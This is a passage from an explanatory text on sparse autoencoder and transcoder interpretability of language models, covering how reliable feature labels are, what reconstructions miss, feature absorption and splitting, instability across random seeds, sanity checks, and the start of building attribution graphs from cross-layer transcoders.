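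Bricken and colleagues tested how well a label based on a feature's activating examples predicts the feature's effect. They gave such labels to a language model and had it predict which tokens the feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels therefore give some information about the features' effects, but not enough for a researcher to assume the effect without checking it.

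A short label can miss how the text that activates a feature relates to what the feature helps to predict. One feature in the same study responds to DNA sequences and also to the "5'-" that conventionally comes before one. Turning it off made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed. The label "DNA sequence" fits what the feature helps to predict slightly better than it fits the text that activates it.

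The Qwen team give an example where a feature's activation and its direction both matched its label. A model had started mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, and a Chinese-language feature was highly active on the answer. When the team suppressed the feature's direction, the Chinese disappeared.

### Features that single neurons do not reveal

The main example in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) was an Arabic-script feature. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, although it was very rare in the training text. That share was 25% for the feature's weakest activations and 98% for activations above 5, so the label "Arabic script" fits strong activations much better than weak ones.

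The feature was spread over many neurons. Twenty-seven of them had a weight of magnitude at least 0.1 in its decoder direction, and the three weights largest in magnitude were negative. The SAE also had a Hebrew feature, but the researchers found no neuron whose top examples included Hebrew text.

The Arabic feature was not active on all Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", but another Arabic feature was active on each of them. Someone who used only the first feature to detect Arabic would miss such text, even though the dictionary as a whole represented it.

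An SAE could in principle find patterns in the text that the model never uses. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held features at high values, the model generated text that matched the features' interpretations. These results are good evidence that the model used these directions, because the SAE had learned only from the activations, with no information about their effect on the output. The argument would be weaker for the few Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained further to preserve the model's predictions.

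The researchers also trained an SAE on a version of the model with shuffled weights. This SAE learned many features for single tokens, but the researchers found the others hard to interpret. The richer features in the real model were therefore unlikely to be due to the text alone.

The Arabic, Hebrew and DNA features were chosen partly because they were easy to test, but the typical feature also did well. In blind scoring, where anything above 8 was quite interpretable, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. These results come from a one-layer model, and later work on larger models has found more problems with labels.

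### How reliable are the labels?

The usual tests of a label measure how well it predicts when a feature is active. They don't directly measure how often the feature stays inactive on text that seems to belong to its concept. When a neuron stays inactive on such text, its label is wrong or incomplete, because the neuron is part of the model, but an SAE feature's label may describe a real concept that the feature detects badly.

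Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably features activate without using labels. They gave a language model 15 activating examples for each feature and asked it to write 10 similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. When they added automated labels to the instructions, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

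One study sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. It removed features with too few examples and those that often stopped activating when the examples were cut to about 20 tokens. Most of the remaining 2,061 features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

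The generated texts that failed to activate a feature seem to be real misses, not just poor imitations of the feature's real examples. The researchers asked people to compare 62 such texts with the real examples. The raters called 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for generated texts that did activate the feature.

Only about 6% of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, which is fairly encouraging. But the filtering had removed almost four fifths of the sample, including rare features and those that need a long context, and these may well be less sensitive. Wider SAEs also had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85–0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000. McDougall and colleagues found that greater width improved reconstruction but had little effect on their automated interpretability scores, so the loss of sensitivity may not show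 up in those scores.

A label can also describe a feature correctly in one language but not in another. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert between them without changing the words. Karne chose features from Gemma Scope 2 that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the text's content.

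At layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, these features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian versions (25.6% in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic). For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the Serbian Cyrillic one. The gap between English and Serbian was much smaller at layer 16, where the rates were 14.8% and 21.0%.

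The comparison with English exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Karne selected features that were active on the original English sentences. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. The SAEs had only 10 to 20 active features per token, and Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in sparser SAEs, so SAEs with more active features might miss less. A more general feature may also have been active in place of the missing one. Even so, the difference between the scripts is good evidence that a label based on a feature's top examples can fail on text with exactly the same meaning.

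Karne got almost the same results without selecting for labels that described content. The problem therefore seems to come mainly from the features, so a better labelling model probably wouldn't fix it. But a label could at least list the languages the feature was tested in.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even perfect labels would describe only the part of the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The most common measure of what it misses is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of the reconstruction error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean.

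Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives measurements for a widely used SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12. The SAE explains 75% of the variance. Because variance uses squared lengths, the unexplained 25% means the error is typically about half as long as the activation's distance from its mean.

The same SAE scores 0.99 on a measure of how well it preserves the model's performance, but a high score on this measure is easy to get. The model's average next-token loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and 12.44 when the activation is removed. The score is the share of the increase in loss from removing the activation that the reconstruction avoids, (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94). A loss of 12.44 is about what the model would get by guessing uniformly among its 256,000 or so tokens, so almost any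 reasonable reconstruction would score well. The increase of 0.11 with the reconstruction means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about 10%.

The score also depends on the site in the model where the SAE is applied. The main SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* recovered 79% of the loss and the largest one 94.5%, but the baseline for those figures is the increase in loss from removing a single MLP layer, so they can't be compared directly with the 99% for Gemma's residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found similar unexplained variance at their three sites, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than replacing the activations at either of the other two sites.

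The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted this error with a linear function of the original activation. Depending on the SAE, the function explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

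This suggests that part of the error consists of directions the SAE hasn't learned, some of which a wider SAE might find. The part that couldn't be predicted linearly may be harder to remove. In the middle layers examined, it stayed about the same size as the SAEs got wider at a fixed L0. Both parts increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

Leaving out the error can mislead, as the toy SAE shows. When A and C occur together, the activation is (1.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is (6.4, 3.2), and the error is (−4.8, −2.4). Suppose a neuron in a later layer adds the two coordinates. Feature A appears to contribute 4 and feature C 5.6, for a total of 9.6, but the neuron receives 2.4 because the error contributes −7.2. Attribution graphs therefore include errors as separate nodes.

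When C is at half strength, no feature in the dictionary is active, yet the later neuron still receives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A researcher therefore can't conclude from the lack of active features that the model has no information about C.

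## Checking whether learned features are the model's own units

An SAE feature is a unit of the SAE, and calling it a unit of the model requires further argument. The strongest version of that claim would require the features to form a canonical set, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set is the only one of its kind, so every successful search should find it. A complete set leaves nothing out, and the units of an atomic set don't break down into smaller ones.

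The neurons of an MLP layer are unique and complete in this sense, but many of them are polysemantic. Some researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would find units that are both canonical and interpretable.

If an SAE's features are the model's own units, they shouldn't depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as the SAE's width or the random numbers it starts from. Most of the tests therefore train two SAEs and compare their features' directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling each direction to length 1. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and directions at right angles have a cosine of 0. Several studies count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, a fairly generous standard that allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

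### Training a wider dictionary

When researchers train a wider SAE, a single feature often turns into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a wider SAE, it became three features: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded text.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives a simple test for splitting. Researchers choose a concept they can label, such as the first letter of a word, then train one classifier to detect it from the single best feature and another from the best two. If the second classifier is clearly better, the two features have probably divided the concept between them. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, "starts with L" had split into a feature for lower-case "l" and one for capital "L".

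Splitting makes the number of features for a concept depend on the autoencoder's width, but it does little harm to the labels because each part still has a clear meaning. Chanin and colleagues also describe a more harmful effect, absorption, where a feature seems to cover a whole concept but is inactive on some of its cases.

Their main example is the word "short", which always starts with S. Suppose the concepts "starts with S" and "short" have directions s and h, each of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activation on "short" is s + h. An SAE can reconstruct this exactly in two ways:

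- It can have a feature for each concept, both with an activation of 1. Two features are active, and the L1 penalty is 2.
- It can have one feature in the direction (s + h)/√2, with an activation of √2. One feature is active, and the L1 penalty is about 1.41.

Because the sparsity penalty favours the single feature, the "starts with S" feature is active on other words that start with S but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one.

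They then found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 looked like a good detector of tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". The model could spell the word, and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations with labelled examples, correctly classified it as starting with S. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. The cosine between its direction and the probe's was only 0.12, about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

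Zeroing feature 1085 affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, zeroing the feature had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model got the first letter of "short" from the part of feature 1085 that pointed along the probe's direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no choice of width or sparsity got rid of it. Absorption may also explain some of the missed activations that Tian and colleagues measured in wider SAEs, since these have more specific features that can absorb a general one.

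### Moving features between dictionaries

Splitting and absorption concern information that small and large SAEs both represent in some form. To test whether small SAEs also miss some information entirely, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. For each feature in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the feature novel and added it to the smaller SAE. If it was higher, they replaced the feature's counterparts in the smaller SAE with it, because adding it alongside them would represent the same information twice.

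In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so these features accounted for roughly half the benefit of doubling the width. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the larger SAE.

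The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. Leask and colleagues found novel features each time they increased the width, up to 12,288, and also when they compared two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't prove that every dictionary is incomplete, and they did not study the largest SAEs. But anyone who claims a particular dictionary is complete should at least check that a wider one adds nothing new.

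Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE features are atomic by using a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 features on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE, and about four of those features were active for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the labels of such parts picked the matching original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

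The parts were similar to the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. This suggests that some features in wide SAEs are combinations of features in narrower ones. The same sparsity penalty that causes absorption also causes this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features needs two of them to reconstruct a blue square, while an SAE with nine can use a single feature for each combination.

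The evidence that features are not atomic is good but not conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something specific to Einstein that the parts lack. Even a perfect breakdown would not show that the model itself assembles the direction from those parts. The result does show that a single clear label is not enough to conclude that a feature is indivisible.

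Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a sparse autoencoder's width to suit the task. They tested how well a classifier could recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, from a single feature. The effect of width on accuracy varied across the eight datasets they used. This is decent evidence that no single width is best for everything. It's less helpful to someone starting a new project, who needs labelled examples to find the best width, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify it.

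### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. If a dictionary recovers a unique list of features, changing the seed should change only their order.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

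SAEs trained on a Pythia model with different seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B and SAEs with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on an automated test. Its closest available partner in the second SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would not have known that the model's activations contained a direction for these citations.

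Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlap with each other much more than TopK SAEs do. That probably explains why Leask and colleagues, who also used a sparsity penalty, could match 94% of features between SAEs of the same size. Greater stability involves a trade-off, however. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several SAE designs, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

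| SAE design | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, much higher than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found. The two studies used different models and widths, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, so neither percentage can be quoted for SAEs in general.

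Training on more data makes SAE features more stable, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 5 million tokens were enough for good reconstruction, but only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An SAE can therefore achieve good reconstruction long before its features stabilise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

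The features that recur also tend to matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues set either stable or unstable features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions became. They removed four times as many unstable features, since those were active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage. Unstable features were also more often about spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Of their labels, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

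As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Different runs divided that part up differently. To see how this can happen, suppose some activations lie in a plane and point in every direction equally often. An SAE can reconstruct all of them with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, at most two of which are active at a time. Another SAE can do the same with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest directions in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature in one has a match in the other. Both SAEs are equally good, and neither set of directions is more the model's own than the other.

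Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data. Features that shared a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

Paulo and Belrose interpret their results as showing that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but doesn't list the features the model "truly" uses. The data experiment supports the claim that the division is useful. When the amount of data changed, the SAEs' scores changed little on a test that removes the features for one class of text and checks that other classes are unaffected, even though most of the individual features were different. An SAE's features can therefore be useful for a task even if a new training run would produce different ones.

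Anyone can run the seed test by training a second SAE, which takes a lot of compute for a large model but much less than training the model itself. Comparing public dictionaries is less reliable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope release had started from the same seed, so some of the agreement between them may come from that.

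### Replacing learned parts with random ones

Researchers often defend a dictionary by its scores on standard tests. For this to be good evidence, a dictionary that had learned little should get low scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with versions in which they restricted one part of the SAE to random values:

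- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Training adjusts the encoder.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights that never change. Training adjusts the decoder and the thresholds that determine whether a feature is active.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions, which may change during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started. Training also adjusts the encoder.

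These are the results for SAEs with about 160 active features per token, using BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens:

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

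Researchers test concept detection by picking the feature that best separates texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Guessing would score 0.5. The random versions lost surprisingly little on this test. One reason is that each SAE had 73,728 features, so some would line up with a concept by chance.

The editing test changes one fact about a subject while trying to leave the others alone. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor. Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE.

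The soft-frozen decoder is also the least random of the three versions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real concept, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in this model would typically reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a component of about 0.31. The variance explained fell to 69%, but the editing score was still 0.68, so most of the score remained even though the directions had little room to learn.

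The soft-frozen version also did nearly as well as the trained SAE on an automated test of its labels, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.90. However, this test mainly checks the encoder, and the soft-frozen version had a trained one. The version with a frozen encoder is a fairer test of whether random units get good labels. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen result still shows that a feature can have an excellent label while its decoder direction stays close to random.

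Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right width and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. Real activations aren't made of independent random directions, so the percentages probably don't carry over to language models, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how SAEs are tested, not as a verdict against SAEs.

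Gerasimov and colleagues randomised the model instead of the SAE, training SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with untrained random weights. The features could still get high scores for their labels, but few recurred across seeds, whereas many did in the trained GPT-2. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a high label score that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

### Checking the most active features

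The usual scores average over all features equally, although some account for much more of the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this hides problems in the features that people are most likely to rely on. They begin by asking what a dictionary is for. Their answer is that it should provide "atomic interpretable units", by which they mean units to which one can assign a cause without having to break them down further. They derive five requirements from this:

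- No two features represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a feature.
- Each feature represents one concept.
- No feature is dead.
- Only a few features are active on each input.

These requirements depend on which concepts are chosen and how fine-grained they should be, so a dictionary can be good for one purpose and poor for another. None of the five requires that training with a new random seed produce the same features, so a dictionary could meet them all without being unique.

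Zhang and Wang measured a feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 60%. They divided each SAE's features into four groups by average dominance and tested the labels in each group. They gave a language model a label and three texts on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to order the texts by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. This test is stricter than predicting only whether a feature is active, because a label can be accurate enough for that and still be wrong about what makes the activation strong.

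Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This small gap varied by SAE design. It was largest for BatchTopK, at 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant, and was not significant for JumpReLU. A feature might also score low because it is hard to describe, not because it has several meanings. However, Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in artificial data with known concepts, where they didn't need a language model to judge the labels. Dominant features are therefore probably somewhat more polysemantic, but the difference is too small to justify distrusting them all.

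Redundancy may be the bigger problem. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature, where near-duplicates are features whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. Some of these pairs are active in different places but write nearly the same thing, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature was active on "the" (316 tokens) and another on possessives such as "whose" (57 tokens), and only 7 tokens activated both. Yet adding either feature's decoder direction to the model's activations raised the logit of the same test word, "aim", by about 0.6 on average.

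Someone looking only at the activating examples would label these as two unrelated features. An explanation of the model's answer might include one of them on one prompt and the other on a similar prompt, even if the contribution to the answer was the same. A reader can check for this using only the SAE's weights, by listing the features whose decoder directions are close to that of the feature of interest. Zhang and Wang distinguish sharding from absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one, but both can occur in the same dictionary.

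Dominance measures a feature's share of the activation inside the SAE, not its effect on the model's output. A highly dominant feature may have little effect on a given answer, so the check is most useful for features that another test has already shown to matter.

### Holding several levels in one dictionary

If narrow SAEs have general features and wide ones have specific features, we can try to train one dictionary that keeps both. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by nesting SAEs of increasing size inside one another. Suppose the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The first 1,000 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 4,000 and the full 16,000. Training reduces the reconstruction errors of all the sizes together.

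This discourages absorption. In the earlier example, where the activation for "short" is s + h, suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 1,000 and the feature for "short" comes later. If "starts with S" is inactive, the smallest SAE reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If "starts with S" is active at 1, the error is h and the squared error falls to 1. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active on "short", and the later feature only has to add h.

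There is fairly good evidence that this helps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes the design as reducing absorption when concepts form a hierarchy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to be the best or nearly the best at detecting concepts from a few features and at removing a chosen concept, and that their performance holds up as they get wider.

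But nesting doesn't make a dictionary canonical. Researchers still choose the sizes, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nothing guarantees the same features will appear in another training run. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, the Matryoshka design was one of the three that recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. In Zhang and Wang's test, its most dominant features had worse labels than the others.

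Nesting may improve stability, however. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that nests SAEs by the number of active features instead of by width. Only 2.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but it explained slightly less of the variance. They also built a more stable dictionary without nesting. They pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the result, which reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

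### What one can say about a feature

Whether these tests could refute a claim about feature 6510 depends on how the claim is worded. "This dictionary contains a feature that is active on most tokens starting with S" is true, and none of the tests could refute it, because it describes an SAE whose weights are fixed. Anyone can check it by running the SAE on text, and training another SAE with a new seed wouldn't make it false.

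"The model represents whether a word starts with S" is a claim about the model. It is well supported by the model's ability to name the letter, the probe and the experiment on feature 1085. The claim would hold even if no SAE had a tidy feature for the letter S.

The claim "the model has exactly this feature for words that start with S" is false for feature 6510, because the feature is inactive on "short" while the model still uses the information that the word starts with S. If a feature has no known failure of this kind, the claim would still need evidence that a similar feature recurs across seeds and widths, that the feature is active on all cases of the concept, and that no other feature writes the same direction. A feature that passed these tests would be a much better candidate for something the model itself uses, but a wider SAE could still split it. Claims about the number of features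 are even weaker, since "there are two features for the letter L" describes one SAE at one width and is almost no evidence of how many parts the model has.

Features that fail the seed test can still support a claim about them as a group. If different runs divide the same plane in different ways, the model may represent something in that plane even though no claim about a single direction in it is true. Researchers can then study what the activations in the plane have in common without deciding which dictionary divided it correctly.

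## Building an attribution graph from transcoder features

An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on a single prompt. This helps explain what made a feature active and whether it affected the model's answer, which we can't learn from its activation alone. Most published graphs use transcoder features because tracing contributions between SAE features through an MLP is hard.

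### Why SAE features make awkward circuits

Suppose we train one SAE on the residual stream before an MLP and another on the MLP's output. The first SAE has a feature for Polish surnames, and we want to know how much that feature contributes to some feature in the second. The contribution passes through the MLP's neurons. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1.5), where p is the activation of the Polish-surname feature and q is the activation of another feature in the first SAE. If p = 1 and q = 0, the neuron outputs 0, and a small change in p has no effect. If p = 1 and q = 1, the neuron outputs 0.5, and raising p by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. The strength of the link therefore depends on q. In a real model, the link may run through thousands of neurons, each active under its own conditions.

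We can still measure the link on one prompt. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this measurement wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. The underlying reason, according to Ameisen and colleagues, is that SAEs decompose representations and not computations.

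Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. A single feature therefore covers the step from the MLP's input to its output, which the MLP's neurons would otherwise carry out together.

The transcoder also contains a nonlinear function, but Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that it acts on the transcoder's features rather than on the MLP's neurons. These features are sparse and mostly interpretable, so each can be a node in the graph. The input to a feature's ReLU is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The same approach works with the MLP's neurons, as in Arora and colleagues' study of the Dallas question, but neurons are more often polysemantic than features.

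For two transcoder features at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues compute the direct contribution of the earlier one as

activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder weights)

Only the activation depends on the prompt, so researchers can study the dot product from the weights without running any text. For one feature in GPT-2, the tokens whose embeddings best matched the encoder weights included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that many large weights connect features that are never active together, so those connections probably never affect what the model does.

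Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from each, without knowing which were which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, gave a better trade-off between interpretability and model performance than SAEs.

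### Features that write to several layers

A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP, so covering a whole model takes one transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

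where x(ℓ) is the residual stream and E(ℓ) contains the encoder weights. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where D(k→ℓ) contains the directions that layer k's features write to layer ℓ. For example, the reconstruction at layer 3 adds up what features from layers 1, 2 and 3 write there.

All the layers train together. The loss is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors across layers, plus a penalty for each feature of

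λ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

Here a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and d is one vector made by joining all the feature's decoder directions. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty for a strongly active feature is about λ however many layers it writes to.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, and on an 18-layer research model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Training is expensive, but outside groups can afford it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one with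 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,800 hours.

### Rewriting the model for one prompt

The simplest way to use a CLT is to run the model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. Running it is a demanding test of the CLT, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the CLT was not trained on such altered inputs.

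With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a model that disagrees with the original on half of such prompts is a poor basis for explaining any one answer.

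They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They first run the original model and record its activations. They then make three changes to its computation:

1. They replace the MLPs with CLT features.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the recorded values. An attention pattern sets how much each head takes from each earlier token. A normalisation denominator is the number by which the model divides the residual stream before a layer reads it. Both normally depend on the input in a nonlinear way.
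3. They add the CLT's reconstruction error back at every layer and token position, as a fixed vector.

The only remaining nonlinear functions are inside the features. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved from a token but not why the head attended to that token.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on the prompt because it adds back the CLT's reconstruction errors, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. If one coordinate of an MLP's output is 5 and the CLT reconstructs it as 3, the error is 2, and adding it back gives 5. If the CLT had reconstructed it as −7, the error would be 12 and the total would still be 5. The outputs would match even if the CLT's features never activated, since the error would contain the entire MLP output. The 50% figure has limits, but unlike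 the exact match, it could have come out differently.

Even a transcoder that accurately reconstructs a model's activations without any correction can compute them differently from the model. An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with the absolute value function, which a model can compute with two neurons as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If a transcoder's training data contained only x = 2 and x = −2, it could match the model perfectly on those inputs by always returning 2, but it would be wrong for x = 5. Large and varied training data makes such a simple failure unlikely, but it may still occur on rare inputs.

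Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the local replacement model's responses to changes match those of the original model. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Measuring mechanistic faithfulness requires intervening on both models.

### Computing an edge

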